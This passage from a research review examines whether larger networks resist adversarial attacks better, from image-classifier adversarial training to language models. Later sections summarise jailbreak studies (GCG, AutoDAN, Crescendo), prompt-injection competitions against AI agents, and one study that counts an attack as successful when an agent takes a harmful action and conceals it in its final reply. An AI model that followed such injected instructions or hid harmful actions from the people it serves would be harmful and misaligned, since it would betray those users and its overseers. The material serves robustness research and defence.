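Testing the network on unaltered images would not have revealed the problem, because its error on those was 13.9% at the most robust point and 13.4% at the end. The same thing happened on other datasets and under l2 attacks:

| Dataset | Attack | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | l∞ | 39.0% | 45.6% |
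| CIFAR-10 | l∞ | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | l2 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | l∞ | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | l∞ | 62.7% | 85.5% |

For ImageNet, Rice and colleagues continued training a network that others had released. Its robust error varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next, so the last figure is imprecise.

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. When the researchers used 1,000 held-out training images to decide when to stop training a ResNet18, its robust error was 46.9%, almost as low as the 46.7% they got by choosing the stopping point with the lowest error on the test images. Early stopping also accounts for much of the apparent progress in the field. TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, but this rose to 50.6% when the researchers trained the network to the end. The original PGD method, stopped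 early and tested with the same kind of attack, reached 42.3%.

They also tried the usual treatments for overfitting on the ResNet18, tuning each one:

| Remedy | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on absolute weights | 48.6% | 53.0% |
| Penalty on squared weights | 46.4% | 55.2% |
| Masking a patch of each image | 46.7% | 48.8% |
| Blending pairs of images | 46.3% | 49.1% |
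| Adding unlabelled images | 40.2% | 47.1% |

(The paper's appendix gives 51.4% instead of 55.2% for the penalty on squared weights, which is still well above 46.9%.) Stronger penalties stopped the overfitting, but only by making the network worse on both training and test images. The last remedy added 500,000 photographs labelled by an ordinary classifier. Robust error then varied by almost ten percentage points late in training, so the researchers still had to choose a good time to stop. Combined with early stopping, the extra data was the only remedy that clearly beat early stopping alone. This suggests that too little data was a bigger problem for the network than too many parameters.

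### Why width can help when longer training hurts

Rice and colleagues then trained Wide ResNets of many widths, all 28 layers deep. At the end of training, robust test error followed a double descent curve, and the second descent began at a width factor of about 5. Nakkiran and colleagues had briefly reported a similar curve for networks trained against l2 attacks. The lowest error reached during training also kept falling as the networks grew:

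| Width factor | Lowest robust error | Robust error at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| 20 | 41.8% | 48.8% |

Doubling the width roughly quadruples the number of parameters, so the wider network has about 146 million and the narrower one about 36 million. The rule of thumb for CIFAR-10 puts the ordinary interpolation threshold at 500,000 parameters, the product of its 50,000 training images and ten classes. Robust error began to fall at a width factor of 5, or about 9 million parameters, which is about 18 times that threshold. Networks of this width still misclassified many attacked training images, so robust error peaked before the networks fit those images exactly, unlike in ordinary training.

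These results fit poorly with the idea of effective model complexity, which treats extra parameters and extra training as two ways of fitting more examples. If the two were interchangeable, longer training should have helped the networks already on the second descent, but it made them worse, even at width 20.

Yu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Generalization in Adversarial Training via the Bias-Variance Decomposition*, suggest that the two effects can be reconciled because longer training adds variance and extra width reduces it. To estimate variance, they trained networks on separate halves of the training set and measured how far the predictions differed. Stopping early lowered the variance and slightly raised the bias. Widening the network also lowered the variance, but beyond a certain width it hardly changed the bias.

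Perhaps a wide network, like a linear model with many spare dimensions, can fit its last few attacked images without changing its other predictions as much as a narrow one would. This is only an analogy, and Yu and colleagues mainly measured squared error on unaltered images, not robust error.

They also raised the attacker's budget from 0 to 20 while keeping the network fixed. Bias rose steadily, while variance rose and then fell, peaking near the smallest budget at which the network misclassified more than 2% of the attacked training images. This looks like double descent in reverse, since a larger budget makes the data harder to fit, much as a narrower network does.

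Bias made up most of the error throughout, even when the network fitted every attacked training image. This limits how much extra width can help. Adding unlabelled images reduced the bias, as did starting from a network already adversarially trained on other data. Yu and colleagues suspected that extra depth would also reduce it but did not test this.

Their results also cast doubt on the picture that Mądry and colleagues used to explain why robust networks need more capacity. In that picture, the boundary between classes has to avoid a box around each training point. When the researchers tested a two-dimensional version, variance only rose as the boxes grew. The peak in variance appeared when they used 20 dimensions, so the two-dimensional picture leaves out something that matters in image networks.

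### Networks that never come close to fitting the data

The double descent curve also depends on the activation function. In *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), Singla, Singla and colleagues compared ReLU, which has a sharp corner at zero, with smoother alternatives. They measured a function's curvature by its largest second derivative, which is 0.5 for SiLU, a function that multiplies x by 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and 2 for another function, LiSHT.

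As Wide ResNets grew wider, robust error again showed double descent with ReLU but fell throughout with SiLU. A SiLU network with a width factor of 4 matched a ReLU network with a width factor of 15, but in the widest networks the two activations gave about the same error.

The results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 suggest why the peak vanished:

| Activation | Robust accuracy on training images | On test images, at the end | On test images, stopped early |
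|---|---|---|---|
| LiSHT | 92.3% | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |

The SiLU network correctly classified little more than half of its attacked training images, so it was far from interpolating them. It barely overfitted, but it was no more robust than the ReLU network. SiLU acts much like the penalties that remove the peak in ordinary training.

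A small gap between training and test accuracy is not enough to make a network robust. Singla and colleagues tested a family of activation functions, x/(1 + e^(−βx)), whose curvature at zero is β/2. Raising β from 0.5 to 10 widened the gap from about 2 percentage points to 39, but robust test accuracy still rose from 45.2% to 50.6%.

### More correct answers, but less stable ones

Extra width could raise robust accuracy by improving clean accuracy, by making correct answers more likely to survive an attack, or both. *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) separates the two effects in adversarially trained Wide ResNets. It defines perturbation stability as the share of test images for which the attacker cannot change the network's answer, whether that answer is right or wrong. (Zhu and colleagues use the same name for a different quantity.)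 An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the answer is correct and stable.

Their training loss has two parts:

loss on the original image + λ × extra loss caused by the attack

Ordinary adversarial training has λ = 1. TRADES replaces the second part with a measure of how much the attack changes the network's output, and its inventors recommended λ = 6. The following figures are for CIFAR-10 and a 20-step PGD attack. The last column gives survival, which is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy:

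| Training | Width factor | λ | Clean accuracy | Stability | Robust accuracy | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1 | 6 | 76.3% | 69.3% | 47.8% | 63% |
| TRADES | 10 | 6 | 84.9% | 67.3% | 54.2% | 64% |
| TRADES | 10 | 18 | 82.2% | 72.0% | 56.4% | 69% |
| Ordinary | 1 | 1 | 77.3% | 66.5% | 48.0% | 62% |
| Ordinary | 10 | 1 | 85.6% | 61.6% | 50.1% | 59% |
| Ordinary | 10 | 2 | 85.4% | 65.7% | 55.8% | 65% |

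At a fixed λ, the wider network had higher clean accuracy but lower stability, and Wu and colleagues conclude that wider networks are more vulnerable to perturbation. However, stability also includes wrong answers that stay wrong under attack. With TRADES and λ = 6, these made up 21.5% of the test images for the narrow network and 13.1% for the wide one, which more than accounts for the wide network's lower stability. The attacker overturned about the same share of correct answers in both networks.

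The evidence against wider networks is stronger for ordinary adversarial training, where the survival rate under attack fell from 62% to 59% as width increased. Some of this drop may come from harder images that only the wide network classifies correctly.

A larger λ restored the benefit of width. For TRADES, the best λ tested was 9 at width factor 1, 12 at width factor 5 and 18 at width factor 10, with robust accuracy of 48.0%, 55.6% and 56.4% respectively. With λ fixed at 6, the widest network did slightly worse than the middle one. Researchers often tune λ on a small network to save time and then reuse it on a large one, which can make extra width look useless or harmful.

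Wu and colleagues therefore propose finding the best balance between the two parts of the loss on a small network, then adjusting λ while training a larger one to keep that balance. For the widest network, this took 50 GPU hours, including the tuning, compared with 192 for trying six values of λ. The method also gave higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack, 54.7% compared with 53.1% for standard TRADES.

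These results bear on Hassani and Javanmard's theorem, in which extra parameters often made adversarial training less effective. Hassani and Javanmard minimised only the worst-case error, which corresponds to keeping λ at 1 for every size. The experiments suggest that raising λ with size would remove at least some of the harm, though nobody has shown this for the model in the theorem.

Wu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason for the loss of stability. They prove that, in the kernel regime, the slope of the loss near an input is at most on the order of the square root of width times depth. This is only an upper bound, but when they estimated the slopes during training, wider networks had steeper ones.

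### Where the extra parameters go

Two networks with the same number of parameters can differ a lot in robustness, depending on how the parameters are distributed across layers. A Wide ResNet has three stages. The number of filters per layer doubles from each stage to the next, so a block of layers in the last stage has about 16 times as many parameters as a block in the first.

In *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2021) gave each of a network's three stages 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks and adversarially trained all 125 combinations on CIFAR-10. Some networks with about 20 million parameters were more robust than networks with over 80 million. Robust accuracy differed by up to 6 percentage points among networks with about 20 million parameters.

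The best network had 9, 7 and 1 blocks in its three stages. It had 22 million parameters, half as many as the standard design with 5 blocks in each stage, which came 45th. The top five all had only 1 or 3 blocks in the last stage. Removing blocks from only the first or only the second stage made the network less robust, while removing them from only the last made it more robust.

Width had a similar effect. Cutting the width factor of the last stage from 10 to 4 gave about 54% robust accuracy with 17 million parameters, roughly matching the best network from the depth experiment. Cutting it further to 2 reduced robustness, so the last stage still needs some capacity.

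Huang and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off between capacity and steepness. They derive an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of networks with random weights, in which a fully connected layer with h inputs and h outputs contributes a factor of 2√h × s, where s is the standard deviation of its weights. This factor grows with width if s stays the same, but under He initialisation s is √(2/h), so the factor is about 2.8 at any width. The bound then grows with depth but not with width, so it cannot explain why removing filters from the last stage helped, and their experiments are better evidence than this explanation.

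Later studies found similar patterns. *RobArch* (2023) reports that four-stage networks are more robust when depth increases over the first three stages and the last stage is much shallower. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) covers 343 combinations of depths and 512 of widths. For the same computation, deep and narrow networks were more robust than shallow and wide ones, which fits the suspicion that depth helps where width does not. The paper recommends depths in the ratio 2:2:1 across the three stages, and width factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1.

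Most experiments on size enlarge every stage of the network at once, which puts about three-quarters of the new parameters into the last stage, where they seem to help least. These experiments probably understate what a larger network could achieve with a better layout.

### What more computing power buys

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10 with 36 million to 266 million parameters. They also varied the loss, the activation function, the number of attack steps, the length of training and the use of generated images. For each level of computing power, they took the network with the best accuracy under AutoAttack and fitted a curve:

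robust accuracy (%) = 50.86 × (training computation)^0.01

The exponent is so small that ten times as much computation multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 60% to about 61.4%. Going from 60% to 70% would take about five million times as much computation, but that figure is very sensitive to rounding, and an exponent of 0.015 would reduce it to about 30,000. The curve does not isolate the effect of adding parameters, because it also includes other ways of spending computation, such as extra attack steps. When the training set included generated images, size mattered more and the choice of loss mattered less.

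Their best network reached 60.1%. With the published settings for a leading network of the time, they got 59.9% instead of the reported 63.6% and could not find out why. Small details of training can therefore matter more than a tenfold increase in computation.

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, separated the effects of model size and data. They trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images in the style of CIFAR-10. Nearly all the networks saw each image only once, so they had little chance to memorise it. With N parameters and D images of perfect quality, the fitted law is:

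loss = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

The loss combines performance on original and attacked images. To turn it into robust accuracy, the researchers fitted a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496 × loss. With imperfect images, the last two constants change. For their best image generator, 9.89 becomes about 7.5 and 0.48 becomes about 0.56. With 10 million images from that generator, the law gives:

| Parameters | Predicted robust accuracy |
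|---|---|
| 6 million | 58% |
| 53 million | 63% |
| 316 million | 65% |
| 10 billion | 68% |
| Unlimited | 70% |

These figures are for a 40-step PGD attack, and AutoAttack would typically lower them by about a point. Larger networks do better across the whole range, but each increase in size helps less. At 316 million parameters, ten times as many images would add about 6 points, while ten times as many parameters would add about 2. The law cannot produce double descent, because its first term can only shrink as N grows. It fits these networks well, perhaps because training on each image only once keeps them away from the interpolation threshold.

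The law also suggests that many robust networks have been too large for the computation used to train them. Bartoldson and colleagues compared two networks trained with the same amount of computation. The one with 267 million parameters reached 70.7% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the one with 79 million, trained on more images, reached 71.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues recommend increasing network size and data at about the same rate when the training images are of good quality.

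Their best network reached 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% clean accuracy. It was trained on 500 million generated images mixed with real ones. Judging by the sizes of shallower versions, it probably has about 365 million parameters, which is fewer than one per image. Under the law of robustness, a network needs many more parameters than that to fit noisy labels smoothly, but a network trained on most images only once or twice need not fit their noise.

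### A ceiling near 90%

The fitted law predicts a robust accuracy of 90% even with unlimited parameters and perfect training images. With images from the best generator, the limit is about 84%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of 2024.

The researchers suspected that some attacked images no longer match their labels, so three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked images that their best network had misclassified. Assuming people would classify all the other images correctly, their average accuracy on the full test set would be 90.5%. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because they showed no clear object or seemed to show something from the wrong class. Excluding these images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%.

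The two estimates of 90% agree less closely than they appear to. In a second version of the law, the final constant is 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to about 87%. The human estimate comes from three people who knew the project, and they judged images designed to fool a network rather than people. Still, the invalid images are evidence that a budget of 8 is too large for some CIFAR-10 photographs. If an attacker has turned a horse into something else, adding parameters would not help a network recognise it.

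Researchers can also add computation after training. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) lets models that take both images and text do more computation before they answer. Against strong attacks, this helped a model with only light adversarial training very little. When attacks could change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale, that model gained notably, and so did models with no adversarial training. The paper's explanation is that extra computation helps when attacked images still resemble the training data. If so, the number of parameters is only one of several things that limit robustness.

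### The forecast for ImageNet

Bubeck and Sellke applied their reasoning about MNIST to ImageNet and suggested that a robust ImageNet network would need 10 billion to 100 billion parameters.

Networks far smaller than those in the forecast have become considerably more robust. The ImageNet network that Rice and colleagues continued to train, a ResNet50 with about 25 million parameters, peaked at 37.3% robust accuracy with a budget of 4. In 2024 Wang and colleagues reported in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* that a vision transformer with about a billion parameters, a tenth of the smallest size in the forecast, reached about 71% under AutoAttack with the same budget. Size alone did not produce the gain, because the larger network also had a different architecture and trained on a very large collection of images from the web.

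This result shows that robustness on ImageNet does not require 10 billion parameters. It doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast had no threshold for how high robust accuracy must be. In the MNIST experiment, Bubeck and Sellke looked for a jump to about 90%, and 71% is well short of that.

Training a network larger than the forecast size would not settle the matter either. If it reached 90%, the cause might be better data or training. If it fell short, the result would not contradict the law, which does not guarantee that large networks are robust. A better test would be to train networks of several sizes on the same images until each one's training error fell below the noise level, and then measure their slopes. Early stopping and training on fresh images, which have worked best in practice, both keep networks from fitting their training data that closely.

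## Which regime language models are in, and whether larger ones are easier to attack

During pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. It trains on most of the text only a few times, much as the most robust image networks trained on most of their images once or twice. Developers then fine-tune the model on far smaller sets of examples. A model can be too small to fit its pretraining text exactly but still have many more parameters than it needs to fit the fine-tuning examples.

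Von Berg and colleagues proved a theorem that limits how stable a classifier can be if it fits noisy data. They explain that the result might matter for today's language models because these models are deep in the interpolation regime, with enough capacity to bring training loss close to zero, but they did not measure whether the models are in that regime.

Token counts suggest otherwise. Every version of Pythia, a family of open research models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, which is 25 per parameter for the largest version, with 12 billion parameters. Alibaba used 18 trillion tokens for its Qwen2.5 models, which would be nearly 1,300 per parameter for the version with 14 billion. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the larger Qwen2.5 models trained on only 10.5 trillion tokens, which would still be 750 per parameter for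 the 14-billion-parameter version.

Every token is a training example, and text is noisy because the same opening can continue in many ways, so a model can predict each continuation with certainty only by memorising it. Even with one output per token, the rule of thumb puts Pythia's interpolation threshold at 300 billion parameters, 25 times the size of its largest version.

### How much a language model can memorise

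A direct measurement of capacity is more useful than the rule of thumb. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured it in bits. A model that has memorised a text makes that text easier to compress, so they define:

memorised information = bits needed to encode the text without the model − bits needed with it

The experiments began with random text, which has no patterns to learn, so anything the model stores must be memorised. Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each random token carries 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704. The models were small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters.

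The models memorised small datasets completely. As the datasets grew, the total amount they memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for some 36,000 sequences. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average capacity only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

Morris and colleagues then trained models on real text and used a larger, more widely trained model as a reference, so that general knowledge of the language would not count as memorisation. As they added training text, the amount memorised rose until the model reached its capacity, then fell because the model replaced details of individual passages with patterns that many passages share.

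Test loss showed double descent, rising as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity and falling rapidly once it exceeded that capacity. The model stayed the same size while the dataset grew, so the model moved from the interpolation regime to the classical one. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen a similar effect, in which extra data made some translation models worse. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room to store each example separately has to share information between examples, and that this sharing produces generalisation.

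That explanation cannot account for all the results, because double descent also appeared with random text. No model can learn to predict new random tokens, so the best a model can do is give every token the same probability. The second descent on random text probably means the model has stopped making confident wrong guesses.

The capacity estimate makes it very unlikely that large pretrained models fit their training text exactly. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the largest Pythia model can store about 43 billion bits. If each training token contains just one bit that can't be predicted from knowledge of the language, the training text holds 300 billion such bits, seven times the model's capacity. Even if every parameter used all 16 bits of a half-precision number, the model could hold only 192 billion. Under the same one-bit assumption, the training text of the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5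 model holds at least 200 times that model's estimated capacity.

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) repeated the random-text experiment with its own transformers and found about 0.78 bits per parameter, compared with the earlier 3.6. Both experiments measured how much the networks stored during training, which may be less than they could hold. But the lower figure would put pretrained models even further from an exact fit.

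Morris and colleagues also tested how well one can tell from a model's loss whether a passage was in its training data. This should be easy if the model has fitted its training text exactly, because its loss would be much lower on that text than on new text. They fitted a formula for the test's score to small models and used it to choose training sets for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The formula predicted scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, where 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the actual scores were 0.55, 0.71 and 0.96. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, the formula predicts 0.5 for an average passage.

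A language model in the classical regime, trained on more text than it can store, can still fit particular passages exactly, as an image network might fit a mislabelled photograph. One such model, with 20 million parameters, could reproduce a sequence of Japanese words when given a single token. The passages it memorised best usually contained rare words. These experiments did not test whether such memorisation makes a model easier to attack.

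So pretraining usually leaves large language models in the classical regime, which may be why studies of how their error changes with size generally find no double descent.

### Why fine-tuning is different

Howe and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia and Qwen2.5 models to choose between two labels, with 20,000 examples per task. They replaced the part of each model that predicts tokens with a small classifier, which left the Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters. The Qwen2.5 models had up to 14 billion.

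The 20,000 binary labels used for fine-tuning contain at most 20,000 bits. At an estimated 3.6 bits per parameter, the smallest Pythia model could store about 27 million bits. All the models were therefore heavily overparameterised for fine-tuning, even though they were far too small to memorise their pretraining text.

Although the models had the capacity to fit the labels, fine-tuning may well have ended before they fit them exactly, since it lasted three passes through the examples with a small learning rate that shrank to zero. The labels for two of the tasks were people's judgements of which of two replies was better, so they were probably noisy, and no model reached 75% accuracy on new examples in either task.

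The law of robustness gives little reason to expect a benefit from size in these experiments. If it applied to text, and the texts had an effective dimension of 100, a smooth exact fit to 20,000 examples would take about 2 million parameters. The smallest model had almost four times as many. If the effective dimension were much higher, the smallest models would have too few parameters, but nobody knows what it is for text.

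### Tests on one family at many sizes

Howe and colleagues limited how many tokens the attacker could add and how much computation it could use to choose them, because words, unlike pixels, cannot be changed by small amounts. Their three automated attacks added 10 or 25 tokens to each input. The strongest, GCG, uses the model's gradients, as PGD does. The researchers measured robustness by the attack success rate.

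Pythia provides an unusually clean test because its ten sizes have similar designs and the same training text. The results still depended on the task:

- On IMDB, where the model decides whether a film review is positive, GCG succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest.
- On Spam, where it decides whether an email is junk, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.
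- On WordLength, where it decides which of two words is longer, size made no clear difference.

Differences in accuracy before the attack do not explain these results. On IMDB, that accuracy rose from about 86% for the smallest Pythia model to about 96% for the largest. The largest model was therefore attacked on more reviews, probably including harder ones, and was still more robust. On Spam, the smallest and largest models both scored at least 98%, so the reversal cannot come from large differences in which emails were attacked.

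GCG ran for ten steps on IMDB and Spam but only two on WordLength, so its success rates can be compared between model sizes on the same task, but not between tasks. Each step takes more compute against a larger model. Larger Pythia models also usually took more steps to break, while Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took about the same number.

Size mattered less overall for Qwen2.5 than for Pythia. Larger versions seemed somewhat more robust on IMDB and on Harmless, where the model picks the less harmful of two replies. They were no more robust on Spam, and results were unclear on Helpful, where the model picks the more useful reply. Howe and colleagues suspect that Qwen2.5's very large training set narrowed the gap between its small and large versions. The Qwen2.5 models also covered a much smaller range of sizes than the Pythia models.

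Howe and colleagues also tested chat versions of Qwen2.5 on harmful questions that the models should refuse. GCG succeeded less often with each increase in model size. Unlike the classifiers, these models had received safety training, which teaches a model to refuse such requests, and Howe and colleagues think that larger models learned more from it. Before the attack, the smallest model refused only about 56% of the questions, compared with 98% for the largest. The attack success rate counts only questions that a model first refused, so it doesn't include this advantage of the largest model.

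### Adversarial training and the cost of an attack

To test whether larger models learn more from each example, Howe and colleagues trained the classifiers against attacks. In each round they attacked 200 examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and the original data. They also made the attacks stronger each round.

After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had dropped from above 90% to below 20%. Further training brought it below 5% for models of every size, without reducing accuracy on unaltered text. Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. But each round took so much more computation that they needed more in total. A training step on the largest Pythia classifier takes roughly 1,500 times as much computation as one on the smallest.

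Larger models kept any advantage they had at the start but did not increase it. This resembles the results for image networks, where larger adversarially trained networks are usually more robust. In Hassani and Javanmard's model, extra parameters often make adversarial training less effective, but the language model results show no sign of that.

Larger models also did better when the attack changed slightly. After training against adversarial text added at the end of the input, they resisted most attacks that inserted the text 90% of the way through, while some smaller models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted text placed at the beginning. However, training on random strings, a much weaker attack, helped small models resist GCG more than it helped large ones.

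Howe and colleagues then compared the cost of defending a model with the cost of attacking it. They calculated how much computation an attacker needs to succeed on 2% of inputs after different amounts of adversarial training. When both costs are plotted on logarithmic scales, the results for each model lie close to a straight line. If the slope is s, then:

attack computation needed grows in proportion to (adversarial training computation)^s

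The slope was below 1 for every model size studied. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a defender who uses four times as much compute for training only doubles the compute the attacker needs. If both sides use four times as much, the attack succeeds more often.

They nevertheless think that size might eventually favour the defender, because the whole line moves up and to the left as models grow, so an attacker can need more compute to break a larger model that received the same amount of adversarial training compute. Suppose that moving to a larger model triples the compute the attacker needs, and that the defender also quadruples the compute used for adversarial training. With a slope of 0.5, the extra training doubles the attacker's requirement again, for a sixfold increase in total. This is more than the defender's fourfold increase, even though the slope has not changed.

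This forecast assumes that the lines will keep moving as models grow beyond the sizes tested. It also leaves out the extra compute needed to pretrain a larger model, which is far more than adversarial training takes. But the defender only trains the model once, while the attack figure is the compute for a single input. The comparison is therefore useful for seeing how the balance changes with size, but it does not give the total compute for either side. The slopes were also less favourable to the defender when the attack differed from the one used in training.

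### Larger models can understand more attacks

For chat models, researchers mostly study jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to answer a request it should refuse. Some of these prompts are hard to follow, so an attack may fail on a weak model because the model can't follow the prompt.

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, tested 59 models from 15 families, with between 135 million and 5 billion parameters. They used 70 harmful questions and 12 methods, including simply asking the question. The correlation between a model's size and its average attack success rate was +0.11, which was not significant. (This kind of correlation compares rankings and runs from −1 to +1. A positive value here means that larger models are more vulnerable.)

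Averaging over such different attacks can hide opposite effects. For two methods that use meaningful text, AutoDAN and SimpleAdaptive, the correlations were +0.44 and +0.50, both significant after correcting for the number of tests. In the SmolLM2 family, AutoDAN succeeded 34.3% of the time against a model with about 360 million parameters and 61.4% of the time against one with 1.7 billion.

Wang and colleagues count every harmful answer as a success, whether or not the model would have refused the plain question. Their results for plain questions are therefore essential for interpreting the rest:

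| Model | Parameters | Plain question | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobiLlama | 0.5 billion | 53% | 0% | 36% |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 1.6 billion | 76% | 66% | 80% |
| StableLM 2 Chat | 12 billion | 19% | 86% | 94% |

MobiLlama answered more than half of the harmful questions when asked directly, without any attack, so its score of zero against AutoDAN does not mean it was safe. The larger StableLM, which Wang and colleagues added for comparison, was much better at refusing harmful questions asked directly but did worse against both attacks.

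Wang and colleagues checked how relevant the answers were to the harmful questions. The model families that seemed to resist complicated attacks best gave the least relevant answers, and their relevance dropped most when an attack replaced the plain question. This supports the idea that these models had lost track of the request.

Models with higher scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also gave fewer harmful answers to plain questions (correlation −0.71). But they were more vulnerable to SimpleAdaptive (+0.55) and to Crescendo, an attack that spans several turns of conversation (+0.54). A larger model may be better both at recognising a harmful request and at following an attacker's text, and which of these has the greater effect can differ between attacks.

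### The same size with different training

Differences in training can outweigh differences in size. The average attack success rate for 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama models ranged from 26% to 59%, depending on the version. For MiniCPM's 2-billion-parameter model, the average was 42% after training on example answers and 61% after further training to prefer some answers over others. Wang and colleagues suggest that this second stage can weaken refusals if the preferred answers are chosen for helpfulness and include too few examples about safety.

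They found an even larger difference among three models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's reasoning models. The one trained without a particular focus on safety had an average attack success rate of 29%. The averages for the other two, whose training examples included reasoning about safety, were 7% and 2%.

Models pretrained on more tokens gave fewer harmful answers to plain questions, with a correlation of −0.49, but they were not significantly better at resisting the SimpleAdaptive or Crescendo attacks. Developers may also give larger models more text, cleaner data or better safety training. Comparisons of existing models can therefore mistake the effects of those choices for an effect of size, or miss a real effect of size.

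Even the Pythia models differ in more than size. They were all trained on the same number of tokens, so the smallest had over 20,000 tokens for each of its original parameters and the largest only 25. Training every model on the same number of tokens per parameter would remove this difference, but the larger models would then be trained on more text.

### Seven models and an uncertain judge

In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven models from five developers, with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters, on 250 prompts each. Larger models tended to be more robust, with a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate, but the p-value was 0.12. The comparison is too small to settle much, because with only seven models a correlation has to be about 0.79 in magnitude to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

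The individual models' results do not follow their size closely. Meta's Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, gave harmful answers to 31% of prompts, while Mistral's model, with 7 billion, did so for 62%. Two Llama models with 8 billion parameters did slightly better than Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion.

The direction of the trend also depends on what counts as harmful. Niloy and Rahaman counted answers that a language model judged harmful or partly harmful, and most were only partly harmful. If we count only those judged fully harmful, the correlation calculated from their figures changes from −0.64 to about +0.3. This correlation is no more significant than the original, but the change in sign means that the data do not settle the trend's direction.

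The judge was Phi-4, one of the seven models compared. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet checked its decisions against reliable human labels, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much less harm than Phi-4 did. They describe the headline results as provisional.

Their findings are compatible with the correlation of +0.11 that Wang and colleagues found. Neither study found a significant overall relation with model size, and the two used different models, attacks and definitions of success.

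### Larger and smaller models acting as agents

Many language models now act as agents that can read files or web pages and use software on a person's behalf. This makes them vulnerable to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the material the agent reads. Two large public competitions have measured how often such attacks succeed.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on 1.8 million attempted attacks on 22 models, using direct messages and hidden instructions. Robustness had only a limited correlation with size or capability. GPT-4.5, which the paper describes as ten times larger than GPT-4o, was not correspondingly harder to attack.

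*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempted attacks against 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a harmful action and did not reveal this in its final reply. The correlation between attack success and the models' scores on a difficult science test was −0.31 (p = 0.3). Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored about 85% on the test, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

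Within Anthropic's Claude 4.5 family, attacks succeeded less often against the more capable models, with rates of 1.3% for Haiku, 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. But Haiku was allowed to reason before it answered and the other two were not. Participants could also choose which models to attack, so the models did not face identical attempts.

Dziemian and colleagues therefore reran 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. Opus 4.5 again did best, with 2.5% of the attacks succeeding. Alibaba's Qwen3 VL did worst, at 53%, although the set included attacks that had originally worked on it. Qwen3 VL has 235 billion parameters, so a very large model can evidently be easy to attack.

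*RIPA* (2026) tested an attack on language models that control robots. It reports that every variant of the attack succeeded in all 100 runs against a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters resisted one variant every time but was fully vulnerable to two others. The paper tested one model per size class and notes that differences in model family, safety training and service provider could explain the results. It concludes only that size alone does not make a model robust.

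Developers' own reports allow closer comparisons, because they can run the same test on several tiers of model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes these results for prompt injection:

| Model | Attacks that succeeded within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% |
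| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |

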